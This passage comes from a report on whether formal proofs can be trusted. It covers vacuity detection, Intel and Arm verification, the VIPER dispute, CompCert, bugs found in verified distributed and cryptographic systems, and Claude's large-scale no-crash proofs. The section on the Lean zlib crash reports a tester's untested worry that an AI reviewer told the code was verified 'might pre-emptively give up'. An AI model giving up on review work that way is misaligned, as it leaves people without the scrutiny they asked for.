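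A passing check gives the engineer no reason to keep looking, because only a failure produces a counterexample to explain. The slides *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC*, by Simmonds, Davies and colleagues (2007), put the question "Can we trust this result?" beside the answer "true". The slides list errors in the model of the system, in its environment and in the property as reasons for doubt.

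### Checks to run after a pass

In 1997 Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions.

The 20% figure summarizes one company's experience with first attempts, before anyone had cleaned up the properties. It also leaves out properties that passed for a genuine reason but were too weak. Even so, it shows that specialists whose job was writing properties often wrote ones that tested nothing, and didn't notice until a tool flagged them.

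Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that someone could strengthen without making them fail. The arbiter property is

`always (request → eventually grant)`

The tool replaces "eventually grant" with "false", which produces a stronger property that holds only if there is never a request. If this property also passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample contains a request, and a grant must follow because the original property holds. This gives the engineer a concrete example of the property at work to review after a pass.

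The method of Beer and colleagues was efficient but applied only to some kinds of property. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended it to more expressive languages and examined each formula in finer detail. Purandare and Somenzi object that this work didn't address whether the extra scrutiny was practical or useful. Their objection matters because reviewers may stop reading the warnings if most concern harmless redundancy.

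Some specifications are vacuous whatever the design. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines a specification as inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a simpler version of itself, and shows that this happens exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Suppose a specification requires that every request be followed by a grant, and also that every request be followed by "a grant or an error message". The second requirement is redundant, perhaps because the author forgot that errors were supposed to be an alternative to grants. An engineer can check for inherent vacuity before anyone has designed the circuit.

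Another technique, called mutation, is to plant a fault in the design, such as a grant wire that is always off, and see whether any property fails. If every property still passes, none of them can detect that fault. The share of planted faults that make some property fail is one measure of coverage, meaning how much of the design's behavior the properties constrain. Engineers can also test an assumption by monitoring it during ordinary simulation of the whole chip. If the simulated chip breaks the assumption, either the assumption or a neighboring block is wrong.

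For the arbiter, these checks would catch different mistakes.

| Mistake | Vacuity detection | Planted faults | Monitoring assumptions in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions rule out all requests | Caught | Caught | Caught once a request occurs |
| Assumptions rule out simultaneous requests | Missed | Caught if a fault affects only simultaneous requests | Caught once two requests coincide |
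| No property requires the arbiter to grant anything | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The designer and the author of the properties misread the requirements in the same way | Missed | Missed | Missed |

All three checks take much less effort than careful reading, and they don't depend on the reviewer already being suspicious. But a person still has to decide what a warning means. A vacuous pass can come from a bad assumption, a badly written property or a circuit in which requests can never arrive, and each needs a different repair. None of these checks can detect the problem in the last row of the table, which is purely one of fidelity.

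### What Intel kept checking

Formal sign-off means accepting part of a chip mainly on the strength of proofs. In addition to a list of passing proofs, the team needs evidence that its assumptions hold and that the properties it checked cover the design.

*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes how Intel used proof as the main check on the execution cluster, the part of the processor that carries out its computations. The cluster handles more than 2,700 microinstructions, the small internal operations that the processor breaks each instruction into.

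Simulation could cover only a tiny part of this behavior. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs. All the simulation a large server farm could do before the first chips arrived amounted to a few minutes on one real processor.

Intel still used simulation for early trials and some stress tests of the cluster. It dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and generate random inputs until most of those situations have occurred. The proofs took about 20 person-years of work by a team about the same size as a normal testing team or slightly larger.

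For each microinstruction, the team proved a statement of the form

basic constraints ∧ external constraints ∧ internal constraints ⇒ result = spec(inputs)

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". If the constraints on the left contradicted one another, the statement would be true of any circuit. The team's way of working made bad constraints a real danger. When a proof failed, the engineers refined the specification or added missing assumptions until the proof succeeded or they had identified a fault in the design. This is the mutual adjustment that De Millo and colleagues had warned about in 1979.

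The team guarded against it in two ways. First, they proved the internal constraints separately, by deriving them from an invariant with about 800 parts. An invariant is a statement that holds after start-up and that every step of the circuit preserves. Second, they used software to convert the assumptions into monitors that ran during simulations of the whole chip. Kaivola and colleagues call this extremely useful and report that it led them to refine many assumptions. The proofs could replace most simulation of the execution cluster partly because the team kept simulating the whole chip.

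Much of the human effort went into writing down what each microinstruction should do. Intel's description of its instructions filled two volumes, but the hardest cases were internal operations that often had no precise documentation. The biggest recurring problem was deciding which results didn't matter, because the official description sometimes left a result undefined when compatibility with earlier processors required a particular one.

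The team also listed the five errors that its proofs missed.

| Error | Where it came to light | Why the proofs missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A floating-point store signaled an event incorrectly for certain data | Finished chips | The specification treated the event as something that didn't matter |
| Two threads updated a setting at once, and one update was lost | Finished chips | The team had not yet verified that logic |
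| Some memory loads reported the wrong kind of fault | Finished chips | The cluster followed its protocol correctly, but the protocol was wrong |
| An operation wrongly raised a precision flag | Tests of the whole chip | The design and the specification both reused old material and missed the same change |
| Reading certain constants corrupted the flags of a later comparison | Tests of the whole chip | The team had not yet verified that logic |

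Three of the five cases came from an incorrect specification and two from unfinished work. None came from a flaw in the proof method. This pattern is expected when a certificate removes errors of inference, although five cases is a very small sample.

Only three errors reached finished chips, fewer than for any other cluster in the processor. That is encouraging, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of replacing tests with proofs, because the clusters did different jobs and Intel had been verifying parts of this one for several generations. Keeping some redundancy also helped. Tests of the whole chip caught two more errors, which might have reached finished chips if Intel had stopped those tests because it had proofs.

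The team thought that automatically comparing its specifications with the simulation model would probably have caught at least two of the three specification errors. It therefore began looking for ways to link the specifications to the model, instead of asking people to read the specifications more carefully. This seems wise, given how poorly people did at reading specifications in experiments.

Intel's engineers clearly put a lot of work into specifications and assumptions, as we would expect if their attention had shifted there when proofs replaced tests. But Kaivola and colleagues don't report how much attention specifications and assumptions received before the change. Their team also consisted of specialists who wrote the specifications themselves. A reviewer who receives a finished certificate from somebody else may be less careful.

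### A requirement nobody had written

Even a careful review of these specifications could miss a requirement that nobody had thought of. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which extract secret data from the traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time and discards the results. A processor can leak data this way even if every result it produces is correct.

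Comprehensive formal verification of execution clusters had long been standard practice at Intel when engineers used the existing verification software to look for data leaks in these clusters. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports that the search uncovered potential leaks that nobody had known about.

The earlier proofs hadn't failed, since their specifications described the results of operations and the new checks covered where secret data could end up. A reviewer comparing the old specifications with Intel's manuals would probably have approved them. People began checking where secret data could go only after news from outside the verification team, but they could then reuse two decades of proof software, which is a real advantage over starting again with tests.

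### Checking Arm's specification

Arm designs processor architectures, the rules for how a family of processors behaves. Other companies verify chips, compilers and operating systems against those rules, so an error in Arm's specification could make many correct proofs misleading.

Arm first needed a specification that a computer could run. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate executable specifications from the same material as Arm's ordinary manuals. Engineers could then test the specification like a program. But an executable specification describes what a processor does at each step and is less good at specifying what must never happen, so a new feature could break a basic security rule without anyone noticing.

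In *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, Reid dealt with this for Arm's small embedded processors. He took sentences from the manual's English text that stated general rules about security and other matters, and wrote them as 38 invariants and 23 other properties. He then used an automatic solver to check whether all the invariants hold after the processor is switched on, and whether, if they hold before any step, all the invariants and properties hold after it.

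Together, the two checks work like a proof by induction. The first also guards against a vacuous pass. If the invariants contradicted one another, no state could satisfy them all, so the second check would pass trivially. But the first check would fail, because the state after switching on couldn't satisfy them.

The results were incomplete.

| Security extension | Invariants preserved | Properties proved | Properties that failed | Checks that ran out of time |
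|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 36 of 38 | 21 of 23 | 1 | 3 |
| On | 33 of 38 | 19 of 23 | 2 | 7 |

When a property failed, Reid couldn't tell from the failure alone whether the property or the specification was wrong. The unproved invariants also weakened the other results, because the proofs assumed that every invariant held beforehand. Reid therefore presented the method as a way to find errors rather than a guarantee that the properties held. *Who guards the guards?* (Reid, 2017) reports that the checks found 12 bugs in the specification, two of them security bugs, even though Arm had already tested it extensively. Arm fixed all 12.

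One of Reid's aims was a second specification that processor designers could review without being experts in formal verification. The executable specification was about 15,000 lines long, while the second had 61 general rules. Human judgment is still needed, but people can review the shorter text and use a machine to compare it with the longer one.

Reid also wanted to avoid common-mode failures, in which two descriptions contain the same error. Intel's precision flag was one example, because the design and the specification had both inherited outdated material. Arm's two specifications weren't fully independent either, because both drew on the company's manual. If the manual was wrong about what customers needed, the two specifications could agree and still be wrong.

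The danger of shared errors is greater when an AI system writes the properties after reading the design. Suppose an arbiter always serves component 1 first, although its users wanted equal treatment. The AI system might copy this mistake into the property "component 1 is always served first". The property would pass, and not vacuously. It would also do well on a test of coverage, because it would fail if someone planted a fault that changed the order.

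An AI system that writes properties from the requirements, without seeing the design, can at least arrive at a different interpretation from the designer's. It may still misread the requirements, so a reviewer would have to decide which interpretation is right. Vacuity detection can filter thousands of AI-written properties with little effort, but a person still has to read each one that remains.

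### The VIPER dispute

The VIPER dispute was about how much anyone had proved. VIPER was a simple microprocessor that a three-person team at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, developed in the 1980s for systems where a failure could kill people. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how the ministry's claim of a proof led to a lawsuit.

The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do, the second the steps for carrying it out, the third the chip's main components, and the fourth its individual logic gates. The plan was to connect these levels by a chain of proofs.

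John Cullyer, who led the team, spent three weeks writing a proof by hand to connect the top two levels. Avra Cohn, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, then spent six months building a machine-checked version with more than a million steps. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, note that Cohn's work exposed blatant errors in the second-level description that invalidated the handwritten proof. In one, the description checked whether the previous instruction was illegal instead of the one just fetched. The chips didn't contain these errors, because the second level existed only for the proof.

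Cohn next tried to connect the top level directly to the third. By May 1988 she had a partial proof of more than seven million steps and had concluded that finishing it would take much more work. For the lowest link, RSRE relied on simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns, but nobody had proved that these covered every case. The engineers had checked the arithmetic unit in four-bit slices and argued informally that the whole 32-bit unit was correct.

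Meanwhile, companies were selling VIPER as a proven chip. A 1988 advertisement quoted by Brock and Hunt claimed that no earlier microprocessor on the market had both a formal specification and a proof that the chip met it. The technical press repeated the claim and told readers that VIPER was mathematically free of design faults.

Cohn was the first to object publicly. She warned that such claims could create a false sense of security, since no proof covers the designers' intentions or the physical chip. A *Computer Weekly* article that Windley forwarded to a mailing list (*VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, 1990) shows how slowly her warning spread. RSRE had her report in 1988, but Charter Technologies, which licensed VIPER technology, said it didn't see the findings until mid-1989. Marconi, which made prototype chips, said in 1990 that nobody had shown it the report. VIPER's first commercial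 user, an Australian company building a railway crossing system, had been working with the chip for about 18 months when it started to seek assurances.

NASA commissioned Brock and Hunt, of a verification company in Texas, to assess the proof. They accepted only Cohn's proof connecting the top two levels and called the claim that VIPER had been formally verified "unfounded". Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin of a draft. Brock and Hunt's company was developing its own verified processor, so they had a possible interest in criticizing VIPER, but Cullyer's agreement and Cohn's earlier report make bias an unlikely explanation for their findings.

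Charter sued the ministry in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation, but went into liquidation before the case reached court. Nobody had found a fault in the chips themselves. VIPER had also sold poorly for reasons unrelated to proof, including its slow speed and customers' reluctance to give up familiar processors.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, interprets the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. Martyn Thomas, who headed a software company, defended VIPER by arguing that most of mathematics would count as unproved if only complete formal proofs qualified. That is a fair point about the word, but a customer who reads that a proof covers the chip will reasonably assume it covers every link, and for some cases VIPER lacked even an informal argument.

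The researcher building the proof and two specialists NASA had asked to examine it noticed the gap. Buyers and journalists had little more than the word "proof" to judge by. No machine had checked the whole chain, so this isn't a clear case of reviewers becoming less careful after a machine check passed. A modern proof assistant would have made the missing links obvious, as Lean does when it reports that a theorem depends on `sorry`.

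It wouldn't have helped with a second problem that Brock and Hunt found. One of VIPER's main safety features was that it stopped when something went wrong, for example when the memory failed to respond in time. The top-level specification had no concept of time and left this feature out. It also didn't define signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use it to prove that the chip added two of them correctly. The designers knew about these limits. According to an RSRE retrospective, *VIPER project*, most of the project's problems arose between different kinds of description, such as the English description and the formal specification.

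The lawsuit concerned whether the chain of reasoning amounted to a proof, and the specification's omissions received much less attention. In April 1991 the ministry issued a standard for safety-critical software that distinguished formal proof from "rigorous argument" and preferred formal proof. Applying that distinction to VIPER would have exposed the unfinished steps in the reasoning. But the team could have completed every step without proving that the chip stops when its memory fails to respond.

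## Certified compilers and other verified software in use

VIPER sold too poorly for its record to show much. Other verified programs have been in use for over a decade, and researchers have tried hard to break them. The errors they found show which parts of a verified system fail, and sometimes whether anyone was responsible for checking them.

*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into three categories: formal models, such as a description of a processor; components with no formal model, such as a linker or an operating system; and the tools that check the proofs. Someone who knows the real processor has to compare it with the model, while a linker needs ordinary testing. Experts can check a proof tool once for everyone who uses it.

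### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert's theorem assumes that the source program has no undefined behavior, the C standard's term for operations after which anything may happen, such as reading past the end of an array. If a program performs such an operation, the theorem guarantees nothing about the rest of the run.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) covers everything else that must be correct for the theorem to apply to a real machine.

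| Part of the trusted base | What it does | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq, and its translation of CompCert into a running program | Checks the proof and produces the compiler | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, but no known CompCert error caused by one |
| Front end | Turns the text of a program into CompCert's formal version of C | A few rare misreadings of C, one of which made an array a byte too short |
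| Final expansion and printing | Turns the last proved version of the program into assembly text | Most of the errors |
| Models of processors and of how separately compiled code fits together | Describe each instruction and how functions pass values to one another | A few subtle errors |
| Assembler, linker and standard library | Turn the assembly text into a program that runs | Not counted, because they belong to other projects |

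The errors in the printing step were ordinary mistakes. In a research version of CompCert, the compiler chose the instruction "nand" but printed "and", which gives the opposite answer. In the official version, a faulty test in the code for copying blocks of memory caused the compiler to produce wrong programs on four kinds of processor without warning.

Errors in the processor models were harder to notice. CompCert lists the registers (small storage slots in the processor) that each operation overwrites, and for several processors the list was incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But a developer could have added an optimization that relied on the list, proved it correct, and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

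Monniaux and Boulmé found no errors in the proved parts of CompCert. They regard the errors found elsewhere as common engineering slips that systematic testing would catch. They also remark that academics give much attention to removing axioms and the translation out of Rocq, where nobody had found a CompCert bug. People were examining the trusted base, but they chose what to examine partly by what interests specialists in logic.

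### Six processor-years of random tests

Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah published the best-known test of CompCert in 2011. Their software, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. This method doesn't require anyone to specify what each program should do.

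Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

The researchers found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert, all in the unverified part of the front end. One made the compiler treat a comparison of signed numbers as unsigned, which reversed the answer. Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler rejected the resulting code, so these two did no damage. The researchers also found a few crashes.

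CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover the number-type conversions that had caused problems. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith had found no wrong-code bugs, after about six processor-years of testing.

This is strong evidence that the proof removed a kind of error that every other compiler had. It is weaker evidence about the parts of C that Csmith didn't use, which at the time included floating-point numbers. One of the printing errors that Monniaux and Boulmé list affected a rarely used operation of this sort, a multiply-and-add instruction whose inputs were printed in the wrong order.

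### What safety rules let engineers drop

Aviation has unusually explicit rules about which checks a proof can replace. DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic. A supplement, DO-333, explains how manufacturers may use formal methods to meet some of them.

| Check | What happens if there is a suitable proof |
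|---|---|
| Reading source code to see whether it meets the detailed requirements | The proof can replace it |
| Testing small units of the compiled program against those requirements | The proof can replace it if the manufacturer also shows that compilation preserves the proved property |
| Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise | Engineers check instead that the requirements are complete and look for unintended data flows and code that serves no requirement |
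| Testing the software on its real hardware | Still mandatory |
| Checking that the formal requirements match the original ones | New task |
| Justifying the method and each of its assumptions | New task |

The third row addresses a weakness of proofs. When engineers test a program, they can see which lines never ran and ask what those lines are for. A proof covers every run but establishes only the stated requirements, so code that no requirement mentions could do almost anything without invalidating the proof.

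In this industry, then, the standard requires a shift in review, at least on paper. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. But the standard can only assign the work, not ensure that it is done well, because the person who signs a statement that the formal requirements match the original ones may be no better at reading formulas than the participants in the experiments on temporal logic.

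Airbus had used proofs instead of unit tests on part of the A380's software before DO-333 existed, and it kept the later stages of testing. Tests normally run on the compiled program, so they also check the compiler's work. Engineers who skip those tests and prove properties of the source code instead need another reason to trust the compiler, such as a theorem like CompCert's.

Nuclear engineers have used CompCert while dropping few of their checks. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the reactor company Framatome produces software that can shut down a reactor. Control engineers draw a diagram of standard blocks connected by signals. One program converts the diagram into C, a second checks the C against the diagram, and CompCert compiles it. Nobody is allowed to intervene between these steps.

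The nuclear standard IEC 60880 requires protection against errors that translation tools could introduce. Framatome therefore insists that the checking program share no source code with the program that writes the C, because a fault in shared code could cause an error that the checking program then misses. It also avoids CompCert features that lack a proof. An earlier nuclear project also checked the work of the assembler and linker, using a tool called Valex to compare the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code.

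Yet Berard and Kreckel write that proving the translation correct "does not and will not" make validation of the whole system obsolete. They doubt that any activity in the test bay will disappear. In their view, the proof lets engineers trust simulations of the diagram more and make small changes later more easily. If no check disappears, none has lapsed, and reviewers have no saved time to shift to other checks.

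Berard and Kreckel also examined the compiled code despite the certificate, this time because the code was slow. They found that CompCert handled long runs of memory copies badly. Their revised version of the compiler, together with a reordering of the signals, made the affected functions almost twice as fast. The revised compiler also moved most of the memory-copying step, where the earlier error had affected four kinds of processor, from unproved code into proved code. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before it can use the new version.

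### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

CompCert's developers had years to respond to outside testing, so newer systems better represent the state of verified software when it is first used outside the laboratory.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

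| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer that connects proved code to the network, disk and clients | 11 | Carelessly packed messages let a client slip in extra commands |
| Specifications | 3 | The specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once |
| Tools that run the proof checker | 2 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| The proved protocols | 0 | |

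The connecting layer is small, and its developers had usually stated their assumptions about it in the proof, for instance that the network would never deliver a message twice. But the real network, or the code that handled it, didn't always behave that way. An ordinary tester with no skill in logic could check this by sending duplicate packets, filling the disk or cutting the power halfway through a write. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

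The missing "exactly once" requirement is more worrying. IronFleet's code handled repeated requests properly, so users had no problem. But the verifier would have accepted a version that made a bank transfer twice when the request was repeated. If a later programmer had removed the protection against repeats to make the code faster, every proof would still have passed.

The tool error could defeat the purpose of verification, because an engineer would see a success message for a proof that nobody had checked. Fonseca and colleagues found it by asking what happens when the checker itself fails, which few people would think to ask about a program that reports success every day.

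### The assumptions seL4 publishes

The seL4 project's website lists what the proofs of its operating system kernel assume. People have to trust the hardware, the code that starts the kernel, the short pieces of the kernel written in assembly language, and the way the kernel manages certain processor caches. The proofs don't rule out leaks of information through timing.

One item on the list requires the customer to act. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that these devices either don't do this or are trustworthy. An engineer who connects an ordinary network card has to switch this ability off, restrict it with suitable hardware, or check the driver by other means. Otherwise the device could overwrite the kernel's data even though the kernel's verified code is correct.

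The list is specific enough that a company could assign each item to someone, whereas buyers of VIPER had nothing like it. Engineers who deploy seL4 may not read the list, though, and nobody seems to have studied how many do.

Combining two verified programs can also leave a gap in the verification. Monniaux and Boulmé quote seL4's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would do so. The two projects use different logics, and Heiser couldn't be certain that they made the same assumptions about the meaning of C. The seL4 team prefers to compile with GCC and then check that the machine code matches the team's own formal version of the program.

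### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

All these proofs took people years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and a billion according to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), and no person will read them at either length.

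The libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. Each library has one or more small test programs, called entry points, that pass the random data to some of its functions. Claude worked on 239 of these entry points. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They apply to inputs under 64 MB, on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

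That is a large improvement on random testing for the same property, since the proof covers every input up to the size limit. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that the work exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The choice of property makes fidelity much easier to check. "Doesn't crash" means much the same thing for an image decoder as for a font library, so reviewers can study one general definition and one model of the machine instead of 123 separate specifications. The rest of each statement is a test program, generally written for OSS-Fuzz before anyone had a proof to make easier. This gives some of the independence that De Millo and colleagues asked for in 1979.

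But the people who wrote those test programs were choosing where to look for crashes, and they may not have tried to cover the whole library. A function that no test program calls has no proof, so anyone who wants to rely on a proof has to read the test program and compare it with how their own software uses the library. Most phones and servers also use Arm or x86 processors, so the machine code they run differs from the code in the proofs.

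The property also doesn't rule out wrong answers. An image decoder that returned a black rectangle for every photograph could still be certified never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), which the same research team published in December, deals with software that breaks the implicit rules for its behavior. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A maintainer whose library gains a no-crash proof could stop worrying about memory errors and spend more time on logic bugs. The 123 libraries would be a good place to check whether maintainers do this, since their public review records go back years.

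Proof attempts can also help with logic errors if the specification is richer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had an AI model translate a software package into formal languages and received 16 proposed fixes for bugs and timing problems. They call this excellent bug-finding but say it doesn't show whether the code is correct. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with specifications, so they have an interest in saying that specifications are now the bottleneck. The fixes also don't show what other behavior nobody thought to formalize.

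### A crash in a verified compression library

De Moura presented the Lean version of zlib as a model for verified software. Soon afterward, over a weekend in April 2026, an outside tester had Claude attack a copy of the library. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the result.

The tester first removed all the theorems and documentation from Claude's copy of the code, fearing that an AI reviewer that knew the code was verified "might pre-emptively give up". This is the same kind of lapse that this report considers in human reviewers. The tester didn't repeat the experiment with the theorems left in, so it can't show whether the fear was justified.

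Claude set up 16 fuzzers, programs that generate hostile inputs, and ran them about 105 million times in 19 hours. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known weaknesses in the older C library. It found no memory errors in the application code, but found two other bugs, both outside the part the proofs cover.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates 24 + n bytes of memory. It computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file's stated size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum comes to 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this.

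The bug affected every version of Lean 4 until then. Lean's developers had a fix awaiting approval when the tester updated the post. The bug is separate from the kernel's soundness bugs because it affects running a Lean program, not checking a proof. Lean's proofs treat arrays as mathematical lists of bytes, which don't have this problem, so proving a theorem about the program couldn't reveal it.

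The second bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. It used the size stated in the file without checking it and ran out of memory, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The post at first describes the test copy, including its archive handling, as "purely the verified code", but explains further down that the archive module had no theorems. If a tester who was looking for the limits of the proof could describe unverified code as verified, an ordinary user will probably make the same mistake.

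### Proofs that nobody ran

Cryptography has some of the most widely used verified code, and the field had a bitter dispute in 2026. Cryspen develops libcrux, a library written in the programming language Rust. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) quotes marketing that says libcrux offers "the highest level of assurance".

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in specifications and proofs. In one of the nine, two versions of the code ordered bytes differently, which caused decryption failures in the messaging system Signal. In another, a counter could overflow and restart from zero, which would make the program reuse numbers that must never repeat.

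Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) writes that proof is meant to remove whole classes of error from most of the code so that testers and reviewers can concentrate on the rest.

Bhargavan supports this with the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of generated code and about 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code, little more than 1% of the total. In nine years the developers twice found errors in their specifications. Errors in the connecting code were more common, and users often found them by testing on types of machine that the project's automated tests didn't cover. A reviewer who knew this record could usefully spend an afternoon checking the 1,800 lines.

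The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) responded by reporting three errors in material that Cryspen counted as verified. All three concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers.

The simplest involves rounding. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number x by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number, where d is a small fixed number. In whole-number arithmetic, programmers do this by adding half the divisor before they divide:

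(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ, discarding any remainder.

Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead. That is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is the right number for the reverse operation, which appears just above in the same file. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 832, while the correct answer is 0. Symbolic Software says the formulas disagree on every input for each of the five values of d it lists, which is a slight exaggeration, because both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0.

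The second error was also in the specification, which added two quantities in incompatible representations. The third was a lemma, or small supporting theorem, that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 would always fit in a single bit.

The program was correct in all three places, so the specification errors should have been easy to catch. A proof that correct code meets an incorrect specification should fail, just as nobody could prove the Fermat statement that didn't exclude zero. The checker missed the errors because the project's build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking them. The tool has a command for this that works much like Lean's `sorry`. One setting skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated job in the project that turned it off.

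Cryspen's status table listed "yes" under correctness for the module with the false lemma, even though a comment at the top of the source file described the module as only loosely checked. Bhargavan had written that the project must reverify all its code before merging any change. The build files that Symbolic Software quotes contradict that claim for these modules.

These errors show that everyone relied on a reported success without checking that the machine had checked the proofs. Since no proof had passed, they aren't evidence that people neglect specifications once one has. A reviewer could have found the problem in minutes from the build settings, with no knowledge of cryptography. Lean's comparator tool exists partly to automate this check.

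Kobeissi sells security reviews, and both sides wrote angrily, but the code excerpts are specific enough for anyone to confirm. flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* takes Kobeissi's side. It quotes Bhargavan's later admission to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the public warnings about the bugs.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure there. The projects managed these failures differently, varying in their documentation, how clearly they stated what the proofs cover, and whether their automated tests ran the proofs. Bhargavan's slides in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* report that verification work also uncovered KyberSlash, a flaw in other implementations that could leak secrets through the time a division takes.

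### Where the errors were and who was looking

Four of these investigations counted errors in a way that allows a rough comparison. The CompCert row leaves out the handful of crashes.

| Investigation | Code without a proof | Specifications, models and unchecked proofs | Proof tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues, distributed systems | 11 | 3 | 2 |
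| Kobeissi, cryptographic libraries | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lean version of zlib | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 9 | 3 |

About 70% of the errors were in ordinary code next to the proved part. The table has no column for proved code because that column would be empty almost by definition.

Responsibility for checking these places varies a good deal. Aviation and nuclear rules assign people to check assumptions, translation tools and the finished system. In the four projects in the table, outsiders found the errors. Monniaux and Boulmé report that nobody had systematically tested CompCert's printing code. Bhargavan takes the blame for one of the libcrux bugs, which was in a fallback that never ran on the test machines.

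It seems more likely that nobody had been assigned to test the connecting code than that people stopped testing it carefully when the proofs arrived. Showing that they stopped would require comparing testing before and after the proofs, and none of these studies does that. Unverified libraries also have plenty of badly tested connecting code.

The low count for specifications may also be misleading, because most of these searches were poor at finding specification errors. A fuzzer detects crashes and Csmith detects disagreements between compilers, but neither would find a requirement that everyone forgot. The 105 million runs in search of a crash couldn't have shown that the theorem about the Lean version of zlib would also hold for a compressor that never shrinks anything. Fonseca's team and Kobeissi, who found most of the specification errors in the table, did read the specifications.

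## Audits of formal statements in mathematics

In mathematics, unlike in most searches for software bugs, several groups have looked directly for faulty statements. Most of them examined datasets of formal statements without proofs, which researchers use to test whether AI systems can supply the proofs. Reviewers of these datasets have only the statements to check, so the errors that remain show how much careful reading can miss.

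### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers published in this leading journal since 2020. The team, which included Buzzard, had expertise in a range of fields and experience with Lean, and worked by hand for ten months. They reviewed each finished statement for wrong edge cases, missing hypotheses and disagreements with the paper. When a paper's meaning was unclear, they asked its authors.

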